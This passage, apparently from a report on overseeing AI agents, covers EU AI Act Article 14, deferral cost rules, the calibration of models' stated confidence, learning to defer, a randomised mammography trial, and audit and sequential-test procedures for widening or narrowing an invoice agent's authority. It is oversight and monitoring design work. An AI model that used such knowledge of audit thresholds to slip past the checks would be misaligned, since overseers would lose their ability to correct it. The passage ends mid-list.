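The European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. An agent that pays a company's invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but software that screens job applicants would. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which is current to July 27, 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

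- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt

Human oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

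Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Having someone monitor the system with the power to stop it could be enough, if that oversight is effective. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

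These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The Annex III duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Most high-risk systems in use before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

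The rule on automation bias is probably the weakest part of Article 14. It requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of the bias, but in the experiments on reviewers, warnings did not stop participants from following biased or unreliable systems. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address bias caused by design and context. For example, a provider could explain automation bias well in its manual, but a deployer could still give each reviewer only 20 seconds per case.

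Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers themselves to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's guide for companies, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. That list doesn't include time. A regulator could argue that oversight without enough time isn't effective, but Article 14 sets no minimum review time or catch rate, so the argument could easily be disputed.

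### Whether oversight rules can protect flawed systems

A rule that requires human oversight could do harm if it makes a bad system look acceptable. There is evidence that people often fail to catch an AI system's errors. If a rule treats their presence as a safeguard anyway, an organisation can introduce a system that it could not justify on accuracy alone, and can blame the reviewer when the system fails. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that the legal department approved it, although he and his colleagues had thought it might fall into a legal grey zone. It would surely have been much harder to approve without the doctors' signatures.

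Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, then submit the decision to use it for democratic review and approval. This suits a government agency better than a private firm, because a firm has no voters to consult. A firm could still have someone outside the project check the case for the system before launch.

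The best reply to the argument is that a company can test oversight before relying on it. It can plant known errors and use the catch rate to work out how many errors would remain. In the invoice workflow, reviewers catch half of the agent's errors, and 10% of reviewed invoices remain wrong. If the company had set a limit of 5% beforehand, its review would fail the test. The company would then have to raise the catch rate to 75%, halve the agent's errors or stop using the agent for these invoices.

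Testing reviewers with planted errors can show that human oversight is not always a fiction, but much of the criticism still holds, because the safeguard is now the test result rather than the person's presence. The result also applies only to the conditions tested. Reviewers who caught 75% of planted errors at 6 minutes a case may catch far fewer at 3 minutes, so the company would have to repeat the test whenever the workload rose substantially.

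## Deciding which cases go to a person

The invoice company can plant known errors to measure how much review achieves on average, but it must still decide which invoices are worth a reviewer's time. Researchers call passing a case from an AI system to a person "deferral". The basic rule for deferral is to compare two expected costs.

### The basic rule

Let p be the chance that the agent's decision on an invoice is wrong, q the chance that it is still wrong after a person has reviewed it, c the cost of the review and L the loss from an error. If the agent decides alone, the expected cost is pL. If a person reviews the invoice, it is c + qL. The agent should therefore decide alone when

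p − q < c / L

Having a person review a case is worthwhile only if the reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the loss an error would cause, is greater than the cost of the review.

Suppose a review costs $5, an error costs $100, and reviewers catch half of the errors and add none, so q is half of p. The agent should then decide alone when p is below 10%. The doubtful invoices have an error rate of 20% and should stay with people, because each costs an average of $15 with review and $20 without. The routine invoices have an error rate of 2%, and each costs an average of $6 with review and $2 without. Reviews and errors cost the company $39,500 a month under its present division. They would cost $47,000 if the agent decided everything, and $73,500 if people reviewed everything and still caught half of the errors.

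But 20% is an average, and the rule applies to each invoice. Moving 1,000 of the doubtful invoices to the agent would save $2,500 a month if their error rate was 5%, but cost $5,000 a month if it was 20%.

The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject cases instead of classifying them. It gives every rejection the same penalty, whatever happens to the case afterwards. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Whether it is 88% or 96% sure makes no difference. Likewise, the invoice company needs to know only whether an invoice's chance of error is above or below 10%.

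The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that rejecting a case makes sense only if it costs less than an error. The limit is stricter for the invoice company because its reviewers catch only half of the errors, so a review must cost less than half of the loss it might prevent.

### Different losses and limited time

If reviewers add no errors, the threshold for p is c divided by the product of the catch rate and L. With a $5 review, it varies enormously:

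| Loss from an error | Catch rate 25% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Never review | 50% | 33% |
| $100 | 20% | 10% | 6.7% |
| $2,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.33% |

A company that used 10% for every invoice would waste time reviewing small ones and let the agent decide large ones that a person should check. The reviewed invoices in this workflow are much larger than the others, so their errors probably cost more than $100, which makes the case for reviewing them stronger than in the first calculation. Where money is a poor measure of the harm, the grid of harm and reversibility is more useful than an invented value for L.

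The table also implies that worse reviewers justify more automation. If the catch rate fell to 25%, reviewing the doubtful invoices would save nothing. But when errors are expensive, improving the review is usually better than automating more. On an invoice with a 20% chance of a $2,000 error, raising the catch rate from 25% to 75% reduces the expected loss from $300 to $100.

When reviewers don't have time to check every invoice above the threshold, the company should prioritize those where review prevents the most expected loss per minute. If reviewers catch 50% of errors, a 6-minute review of an invoice with a 20% chance of a $100 error prevents $10 of expected loss, or about $1.67 per minute. A 12-minute review of an invoice with a 4% chance of a $2,000 error prevents $40, or about $3.33 per minute. The company should prioritize the second invoice, even though the agent is more likely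 to be right about it.

### Calibration

The rule needs a value of p for each invoice, and the obvious source is the agent's own confidence. That works only if the agent is well calibrated, which means that decisions it gives a 20% chance of being wrong are in fact wrong 20% of the time. In this invented table, the company has compared the agent's figures with the results of a thorough check:

| Chance of error stated by the agent | Invoices | Errors this implies | Actual errors | Actual error rate |
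|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 | 70 | 70 | 1% |
| 3% | 1,500 | 45 | 100 | 6.7% |
| 8% | 1,000 | 80 | 150 | 15% |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 150 | 30% |

The agent is well calibrated on the easiest invoices and too confident about the rest. If the company applied its 10% threshold to the stated figures, it would review only the last 500 invoices and wrongly automate the 1,000 in the third row, which would cost an extra $2,500 a month.

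Expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between stated and actual rates, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is only 1.75 percentage points, because the easy invoices dominate the average. The gap is 7 points in the third row, where it changes the decision. A company should therefore check calibration near its threshold rather than rely on the average.

This agent's overconfidence is easy to correct because the agent still ranks the invoices properly. The company can treat a stated 8% as 15%. It can find the error rate to within 5 points by checking a random sample of about 200 invoices from the third row, rather than all 10,000. This correction wouldn't help if the stated figures bore no relation to actual errors.

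*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For example, the invoice company could use one threshold for proposals to pay and another for proposals to refuse. This would also help account for the difference in losses, since refusing a valid bill usually costs less than paying a false one.

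### What language models state about their own confidence

A language model will give a percentage if asked how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that this percentage is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right. Tests suggest that the percentages are informative but need checking.

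*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This is bad for deferral because an agent that is overconfident on hard cases will keep ones it should pass to a person.

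In one of their tests, Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty while keeping the question the same. The models received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at which that person would die, and gave the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. Over the whole test, models designed for step-by-step reasoning estimated their own accuracy much better, with an average confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%. The other models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%.

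A later test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found large differences between more recent models. It gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their answers by the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each scoring 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's most recent models in the test.

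ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That is weak evidence of a conflict between the two, since the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied for the best score to three decimal places. The questions were also unlike office work, and included the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. The result that matters for a company is that a cheaper or newer model can be far worse at judging its own answers, so it can't assume that a threshold will still work after it switches models.

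The confidence that very small models state may not be a usable signal. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities a model assigns to its words as it writes are a much better guide to whether it is right, but companies that sell access to models don't always provide them.

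Even a strong model is imperfect at judging which difficult tasks it can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. The model then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An agent that could predict its own success on invoices about this well would help to sort them, but it would keep many that it should have passed to a person.

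### When people miss the same errors

A well-calibrated agent can still pass the wrong cases to a person, because the rule depends on the person's accuracy as well as on p. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a system that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the system should decide despite its uncertainty.

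The same reasoning applies to the double payment. Suppose the agent is wrong about 30% of possible duplicates, and clerks catch only 5% of those errors because their screens don't show earlier invoices. Review reduces the chance of error from 30% to 28.5%, which is not worth $5. The rule therefore leaves these invoices to the agent, but it considers only that option and review without the payment ledger. Showing clerks the ledger would be better than either.

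Breast screening provides some evidence that people and AI systems tend to miss the same cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a product that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that people had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. But both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which people had not found at screening and doctors diagnosed before the next one. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at the time of screening, so these results probably exaggerate the overlap.

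### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues propose learning to defer, which trains a system to take the person's strengths into account when it decides which cases to pass on. Ordinary training with a reject option applies a fixed penalty for each case the system passes on. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the loss from the person's actual decision on the case. The two methods are equivalent if the person does equally well on every case.

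In this invented example, the two methods make opposite choices:

| | Foreign tax invoices | Builders' invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong | 15% | 8% |
| Still wrong after review | 14% | 1% |
| Reduction from review | 1 point | 7 points |
| Confidence threshold of 10% | Person | Agent |
| Learning to defer, with c/L = 5% | Agent | Person |

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. Applied to invoices, the method has four steps:

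1. The company collects past invoices for which it knows both the correct decision and what a clerk decided.
2. For each invoice, the system gives probabilities to "pay", "refuse" and "defer", which add up to 1.
3. Training raises the probability of the correct decision. If the clerk was right, training also raises the probability of "defer".
4. On a new invoice, the system takes the option with the highest probability.

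The quantity that training minimises for each invoice is

−log P(correct decision) − m × log P(defer)

where m is 1 if the clerk was right and 0 if the clerk was wrong. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible solution defers exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the system. Their method can also include the cost of asking the person.

A company could instead train the agent first, estimate how often the agent and the clerk are right on each kind of case, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to handle two kinds of case and the clerk is perfect at one of them. Trained alone, the model may produce mediocre results on both. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it specialise in the kind the clerk finds hard. They expect this advantage to be greatest when data or the model's capacity is limited.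 A company that rents a large general-purpose model therefore probably gives up less of this advantage by training only a separate program to route cases.

The main obstacle is getting the data. Someone must know the right answer for each invoice. Clerks must also have decided some invoices of every kind, including the easy ones that normally go straight to the agent, or the company can't tell whether clerks would do better on those. It could send clerks a small random sample of the easy invoices to find out. The clerks should work as they would in practice, because seeing the agent's proposal may change the mistakes they make.

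Most of the evidence that the method works comes from constructed tests. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. Mozannar and Sontag tested their version of the method on image, text and X-ray datasets, sometimes with simulated experts.

The usual mathematics also assumes that the expert doesn't change, as *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) states in its definitions. If an experienced clerk leaves, the system will keep sending builders' invoices to the replacement, who may not understand them. An update to the AI can be just as disruptive. In the mammography comparison, the newer version gave more cancers a score of 10, so a rule based on that score would have divided the cases differently. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer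 with Varying Experts* (2026).

### Learning within fixed rules

A company without records of whether people or AI do better could learn from results as it works. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) does this with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options and gradually favours those that have worked well on similar tasks. It must sometimes choose an option that looks worse, because it gets results only for the options it chooses.

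That would be dangerous with large payments, so HAAS applies fixed rules first. A rule can reserve a task for people or forbid AI from doing it alone. The bandit then picks from the remaining options, which range from a person working alone to a fully autonomous AI. Its reward is weighted 40% on the worker's well-being, 30% on quality, 20% on time and 10% on cost.

Pelechano and colleagues simulated software and manufacturing work under five levels of rules:

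| Strictness of rules | Software: share done by AI alone | Software: cost per feature | Manufacturing: share done by AI alone | Manufacturing: cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | €161 | 40.1% | €147 |
| Light | 55.0% | €162 | 38.7% | €145 |
| Moderate | 22.7% | €185 | 14.7% | €151 |
| Strong | 0% | €199 | 3.1% | €139 |
| Very strong | 0% | €244 | 3.1% | €145 |

Stricter rules made software more expensive, but strong rules made manufacturing slightly cheaper. Having no rules was best in four of the eight scenarios, and strong rules were best in the other four. When the two standard simulations ran for twice as long, moderate rules did better than no rules in both, which suggests that the algorithm needs time to learn within its limits.

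These results don't show what would happen in a real company, because the simulation calculated the quality of work from formulas and used plausible defaults, not measurements, for fatigue, trust and loss of skill. For software work, it also assumed that people cost €50 an hour and AI €2, so it is not surprising that giving everything to AI was cheapest in all eight scenarios.

A bandit would also lack reliable feedback about errors on invoices. In the simulation, it received a quality score after every task, but the invoice company sees the time and cost of a decision immediately and may never discover an error. An algorithm that learned only from the visible results would send more and more invoices to the agent, as a manager might if given a bonus for raising α. To prevent this, the company would have to give the algorithm the results of random audits.

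### A randomised trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI can usefully decide where people spend their time comes from medicine. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also gave the radiologists support in detecting cancers.

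AI routing reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which is also the source of the detection rates below. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The last three rows come from the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

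| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancers are the most important test, because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if its rate was no more than 20% higher, and it met that standard. The trial therefore showed that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. There were fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types with AI (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and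 colleagues report this only as a description, so the title of ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) claims too much.

The higher sensitivity is still impressive, since radiologists did so much less reading. Wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists in the experiments on automation bias, but MASAI suggests that a well-designed arrangement can more than make up for such mistakes. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the routing and how much from the detection support, because the same women received both.

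At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so α was 0 in both groups, but using AI still cut the workload by 44%. A company can therefore save a lot of staff time by varying how much human attention each case gets, while a person still sees every decision before it takes effect. For example, if the invoice company required two approvals for every large payment, it could let the agent choose which payments needed the second one.

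### What carries over to office work

MASAI could measure missed cancers because the researchers followed up the women, and missed cancers eventually cause symptoms or appear at a later screening. A wrongly paid invoice may never be discovered. Complaints are an unreliable guide to such errors, since a supplier will complain about an unpaid bill but may keep quiet about a double payment. An office that wants comparable evidence therefore has to look for the errors itself.

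The invoice company could also use random assignment, routing half of its invoices under the current rule and half under a new one, and then audit a sample from each half. The main problem is the number of audits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of wrong decisions from 3.2% to 2.2%, it would need to check about 4,100 invoices from each half, which would take about 410 hours in total at 3 minutes per invoice. MASAI also needed a very large sample to detect a small difference. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the difference in cancers found was not yet statistically significant at an interim analysis of 80,033 women.

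A company can compare the two rules with less work than a screening programme can. It can run both rules on every invoice and pick out those that one rule would send to a clerk and the other would leave to the agent. The rules treat all other invoices identically, so only these can produce a difference in errors. If there are 1,000 of them in a month, the company can send a random half to a clerk, leave the rest to the agent, and check all 1,000 final decisions in 50 hours.

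## Changing the division as evidence comes in

The result of comparing two routing rules applies only to the agent, suppliers and clerks involved, and all of these change. The company therefore needs a standing procedure for giving the agent more cases when the evidence supports it and taking cases back when it doesn't.

### A procedure for widening and narrowing

Suppose the invoice company wants to stop reviewing the 1,000 least doubtful of its 1,500 reviewed invoices. It could do this in six steps:

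1. Define the class of decision and the highest error rate the company will tolerate.
2. Run the agent in shadow, so that it decides real invoices without effect.
3. Let it decide a small, randomly chosen share of the class.
4. Audit a random sample of what it decides.
5. Widen or narrow its share by a rule written down before the results come in.
6. Name the people who may widen it and the people who may narrow it.

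The first step needs a more specific class than "least doubtful", such as "invoices from suppliers the company has used for at least two years, with unchanged bank details and a matching purchase order". A narrow class is better than a broad one because a broad class's average error rate can hide a group with a much higher one. If 500 of the 8,500 invoices that the agent already decides alone accounted for 90 of its 170 errors, the company could take back just those 500, leaving the agent with 8,000 and lowering its error rate from 2% to 1%.

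A company can set the tolerable error rate at the same threshold it uses to decide whether a single case is worth reviewing. If a review costs $5 and catches half of the errors, and an error costs $1,000, review saves more than it costs when the error rate is above 1%. The examples below use that limit.

Agreement between the agent and the clerks in the shadow stage is weak evidence, as with the deployment gate for α. Someone should therefore check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. If the agent and the clerks disagreed on 60 of 1,000 invoices, checking those 60 and 200 of the agreements would take 13 hours at 3 minutes per invoice.

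The small release limits the damage if the shadow results were misleading. If the agent decides 100 of the 1,000 invoices and its true error rate is 5%, it makes five bad decisions a month instead of 50. A release also tests things that shadow running can't, such as whether the payment system handles the agent's instructions properly. Tests before release do miss problems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat in which 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before releasing it said that, within the previous year, at least one agent or feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed.

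### How many clean cases are enough

If the agent's error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. After n checks without an error, the company can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. The bound rises with each error found:

| Errors found | Checks needed to show a rate below 1% | Checks needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
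|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

At 3 minutes per check, 300 clean cases take 15 hours to review and 3,000 take 150 hours. Strict limits therefore take a long time to verify. A company with only 50 cases a month in some class would need five years to collect the 3,000 clean cases that show a rate below 0.1%.

A good agent can also fail the test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 checks without an error. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the company would have to check 1,950 invoices, which would take nearly 100 hours, and allow up to 12 errors.

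The company's existing audits can take months to show whether the agent meets a 1% limit on errors. Each month, the company audits 5% of the agent's 8,500 decisions, or 425. If it finds 8 errors, the estimated error rate is 1.9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.7%, which is too wide to settle the question. Three months of similar results would narrow the interval to between 1.3% and 2.8%, which would show that the agent exceeds the limit.

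### Why repeated looks produce false promotions

A manager who wants to widen the agent's share will probably check the audits repeatedly, and each check is another chance to promote the agent by mistake. Suppose the agent's true error rate is exactly 1%, which is too high to justify promotion, and the company audits 300 cases a month. The chance of a clean month, with no errors in the audits, is 4.9%. If the company promotes the agent after any clean month, the chance of promotion within a year is 45%. If it promotes the agent after any 300 clean audits in a row, even if they span two months, the chance is about 86%.

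The company could get this result without cheating because it gave a borderline agent many chances to pass by luck and ignored the months when the agent failed. Adding up all the audits so far, instead of starting again after each failure, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

One remedy is to decide in advance to check the results only once, after a fixed number of audits, but a very bad agent then keeps working until those audits are done. Sequential tests avoid this because they allow the company to check results continually. The best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two possible error rates, such as a good one of 0.5% and a bad one of 2%.

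The company starts with a score of 1. Each correct decision multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, because a good agent is slightly more likely to produce it. Each error divides the score by 4, because a bad agent makes four times as many. The company increases the agent's share of decisions if the score reaches 19 and reduces it if the score falls to 1/19. Until then it keeps auditing. With these limits, the chance of increasing a bad agent's share is about 5%, and so is the chance of reducing a good agent's share, even if someone recalculates the score after every invoice.

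A company can widen an agent's authority after 194 correct decisions in a row, and each error adds about 91 to the number of correct decisions required. On average, the test takes about 325 audits to promote a good agent and 205 to demote a bad one. A fixed-size test would need about 530 audits to be equally reliable.

With 8 errors in 425 audits, the score is about 0.009, far below 1/19, so the company should narrow the agent's share. The confidence interval was inconclusive because it was used to check whether the error rate could be as low as 1%, whereas the sequential test compares how well rates of 2% and 0.5% explain the audits, and 2% clearly explains them better. The test is less useful when the agent's true rate lies between the two, because it could then lead to either decision. The company also has to choose both rates before it starts, or it could pick the pair that gives the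 answer it wants.

### Grave errors that an average hides

Suppose the agent pays $200,000 into a fraudster's account once in every 5,000 invoices. That adds only 0.02 percentage points to the error rate, but it costs an average of $40 an invoice, eight times the price of a review. A month of 425 random audits has only an 8% chance of including one of these payments. The agent could stay under the 1% limit for years while losing the company far more than it saves.

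Statistics on the average case can't fix this, so the company also needs limits on severity. It could forbid the agent to pay into a recently changed bank account, however good the agent's record is, and cap the total it can pay in a day without review. After a single grave error, the company could also suspend automatic payment for the whole class until someone has found the cause, without waiting for a second error to establish a rate.

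The company can also audit large payments more often, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall error rate. Suppose it audits 5% of 8,000 small invoices and finds 6 errors in 400 checks, and audits half of 500 large ones and finds 5 errors in 250 checks. Each audited small invoice represents 20 invoices and each audited large one represents 2, so the estimate is (6 × 20) + (5 × 2) = 130 errors in 8,500 invoices, or 1.5%. Dividing 11 errors by 650 checks would give 1.7%, because large invoices are over-represented among the audits.

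### What the company stops seeing

While clerks review a class of invoices, the company can compare the agent's proposal for each invoice with the clerk's decision. Once the agent decides alone, the company has no human decision to compare, so it learns about an error only if something else reveals it, such as a complaint, and some kinds of error lead to more complaints than others. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get a known right answer.

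The missing cases can lead the company to adjust the agent in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent's 170 monthly errors are 70 wrong refusals and 100 wrong payments. Suppliers complain about 60 of the refusals but return the money from only 5 of the wrong payments, so the company sees 65 errors. It adjusts the agent to refuse less often. The new version makes 20 wrong refusals and 200 wrong payments. If suppliers react as before, the company now sees about 27 errors instead of 65, even though the actual number has risen from 170 to 220.

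Random audits prevent this, so they have to continue for as long as the agent decides alone. An agent's good record in the trial period shows only how it performed while someone was checking, which is not enough reason to stop the audits.

Checking the file again is enough for invoices because the company can usually establish the right decision from the ledger, the purchase order and the supplier. But checking a rejected job application again won't show how well the applicant would have done the job. To find out whether the software was turning away good candidates, the employer would have to interview a random few of the people it rejected, and perhaps hire some.

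### Drift and new versions

An agent's error rate can change even when nobody modifies the agent. Suppliers change their invoice layouts, tax rules change, and fraudsters learn which invoices get paid without review. Old audits then no longer reflect current conditions, and including them in the average hides the change. Suppose the company finds 23 errors in 4,675 audits (0.5%) over 11 months, then 13 in 425 (3.1%) in the twelfth. The error rate for the whole year is 0.7%, which still looks safely below the limit.

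A monthly alarm can detect a rise in an agent's error rate. If the company investigates whenever a month's 425 audits find seven or more errors, an agent with an error rate of 0.5% will set off the alarm in fewer than 1% of months, while an agent whose rate has risen to 2% will set it off in about three months out of four. With only 100 audits a month, the company would have to choose between many more false alarms and a much longer delay in detecting the rise. This tradeoff is a better basis for choosing an audit rate than a round number such as 5%.

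A new model version is a more abrupt change. The audits covered only the old version, and a newer model can be better on average but worse on the invoices that matter here, or worse at judging when to ask for help. A company that rents its model should therefore ask the provider to keep the version fixed until the company has tested the next one. Earlier audits may also no longer apply after the company changes the agent's instructions or gives it a new tool.

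As with two routing rules, the company can run the old and new versions on last month's invoices and check only those on which they differ. If they differ on 3% of 8,500 invoices, that is 255 checks, or just under 13 hours. The comparison shows which version makes fewer errors on those invoices, but not how the new version will handle a kind of fraud that didn't occur last month, so a small release and a period of heavier auditing are still worthwhile.

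### Why narrowing should take less evidence

Leaving a class of decisions to the agent when it needs review can cost more than reviewing it needlessly. In the class of 1,000 invoices, each error costs $1,000 and reviewers catch half of the errors. If the true error rate is 2%, review would prevent ten errors for $5,000, so leaving the class to the agent loses $5,000 a month. If the true rate is 0.5%, review prevents only two or three errors and wastes about $2,500 a month. The company can also stop a needless review the next month, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

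Another reason is that the company gets more information after it narrows the AI's role. Clerks look at every invoice again, so the company quickly finds out whether it was too cautious. If it widens the role instead, it sees only the audit sample.

The company can build this into the sequential test. If it accepts a 1% chance of promoting a bad agent and a 20% chance of demoting a good one, the score has to reach 80 before the agent's authority widens but only has to fall to 0.2 before it narrows. The agent then needs at least 289 correct decisions to gain authority, while two errors in the first 78 audits are enough to lose it. Demoting a fifth of good agents means more work for clerks, and a company whose clerks have no spare time may not be able to handle it.

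The invoice company's written rule might look like this:

| Event | What the company does | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| The score reaches 80, with no grave error | Raises the agent's share of the class by one step, from 10% to 30% or from 30% to all of it | Head of finance |
| The score falls to 0.2 | Goes back one step | Auditor |
| A payment goes to a fraudulent account | Stops automatic payments in the class that day | Any clerk |
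| The agent gets a new model, tool or set of instructions | Compares the versions, then returns to the 10% release | The team that runs the agent |

The company restarts the score after each step. The accounts manager isn't in the last column because her bonus depends on α. Anyone who stops the payments also needs assurance that a false alarm won't count against them, or they will wait for more evidence than the rule requires.

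### Two published schemes

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for how much autonomy an AI system should have. A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks. These teams have a strong reason to automate, because one study the paper cites found that they receive 4,484 alerts a day and ignore 67% of them. For alerts that nobody would otherwise look at, even a mediocre AI decision may be an improvement.

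The formula is

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

where A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is trust in the system, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ also lie between 0 and 1. Human involvement is whatever remains, 1 − A. Trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, its past performance, and its certainty.

If trust is 1, the last bracket is 0 and the system gets full autonomy whatever the risk. This could be defended for a system that never errs, and the cost rule for single cases has the same implication, but no company can know that a system never errs. The formula is nearly as permissive when trust is high but below 1. With both weights at 0.5 and trust at 0.9, autonomy is at least 0.9 for every task, including the most complex and the most dangerous, which puts every task in the highest level of autonomy defined by Mohsin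 and colleagues (0.9 to 1).

This happens because risk is capped at 1, so it can't reflect how much worse one error is than another. When trust is 0.9, raising risk from zero to its maximum lowers autonomy by only 0.05. Under the cost rule, by contrast, if an error costs a hundred times as much, the tolerable error rate is a hundred times lower.

Other values give odd results too. A system that nobody trusts at all gets an autonomy of 0.5 on a simple task of maximum risk. If both weights are 1, an untrusted system on a complex and risky task gets −1, although the scale starts at 0.

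The trust score can also rise without any fall in errors. Suppose its three components have equal weight and performance is the share of correct decisions. The invoice agent is right on 80% of the doubtful invoices. If its explanations get full marks and its uncertainty is rated at 0.1, its trust score is 0.9, which is enough for the highest level of autonomy on those invoices.

The wider framework is more cautious than the equation. It leaves critical decisions to analysts and raises autonomy in steps. A simple fix to the equation would be to have risk set an upper limit on autonomy and let trust adjust it only below that limit. An agent could then never shut down a hospital's network alone, however good its record. The assumption that human involvement is 1 − A would also need to change, because autonomy and human effort can rise together. For example, a company that has just given an agent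 more authority should probably audit it more for a while.

A more practical scheme comes from the market research company IDC. IDC's *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026) is a consultancy's proposal, and it offers no evidence that companies using it make fewer errors. It would let an AI system work alone on an activity only when all six conditions hold:

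- sustained accuracy above a threshold
- enough real transactions to rule out luck
- no human corrections of high or critical severity during the measurement period
- a complete audit trail
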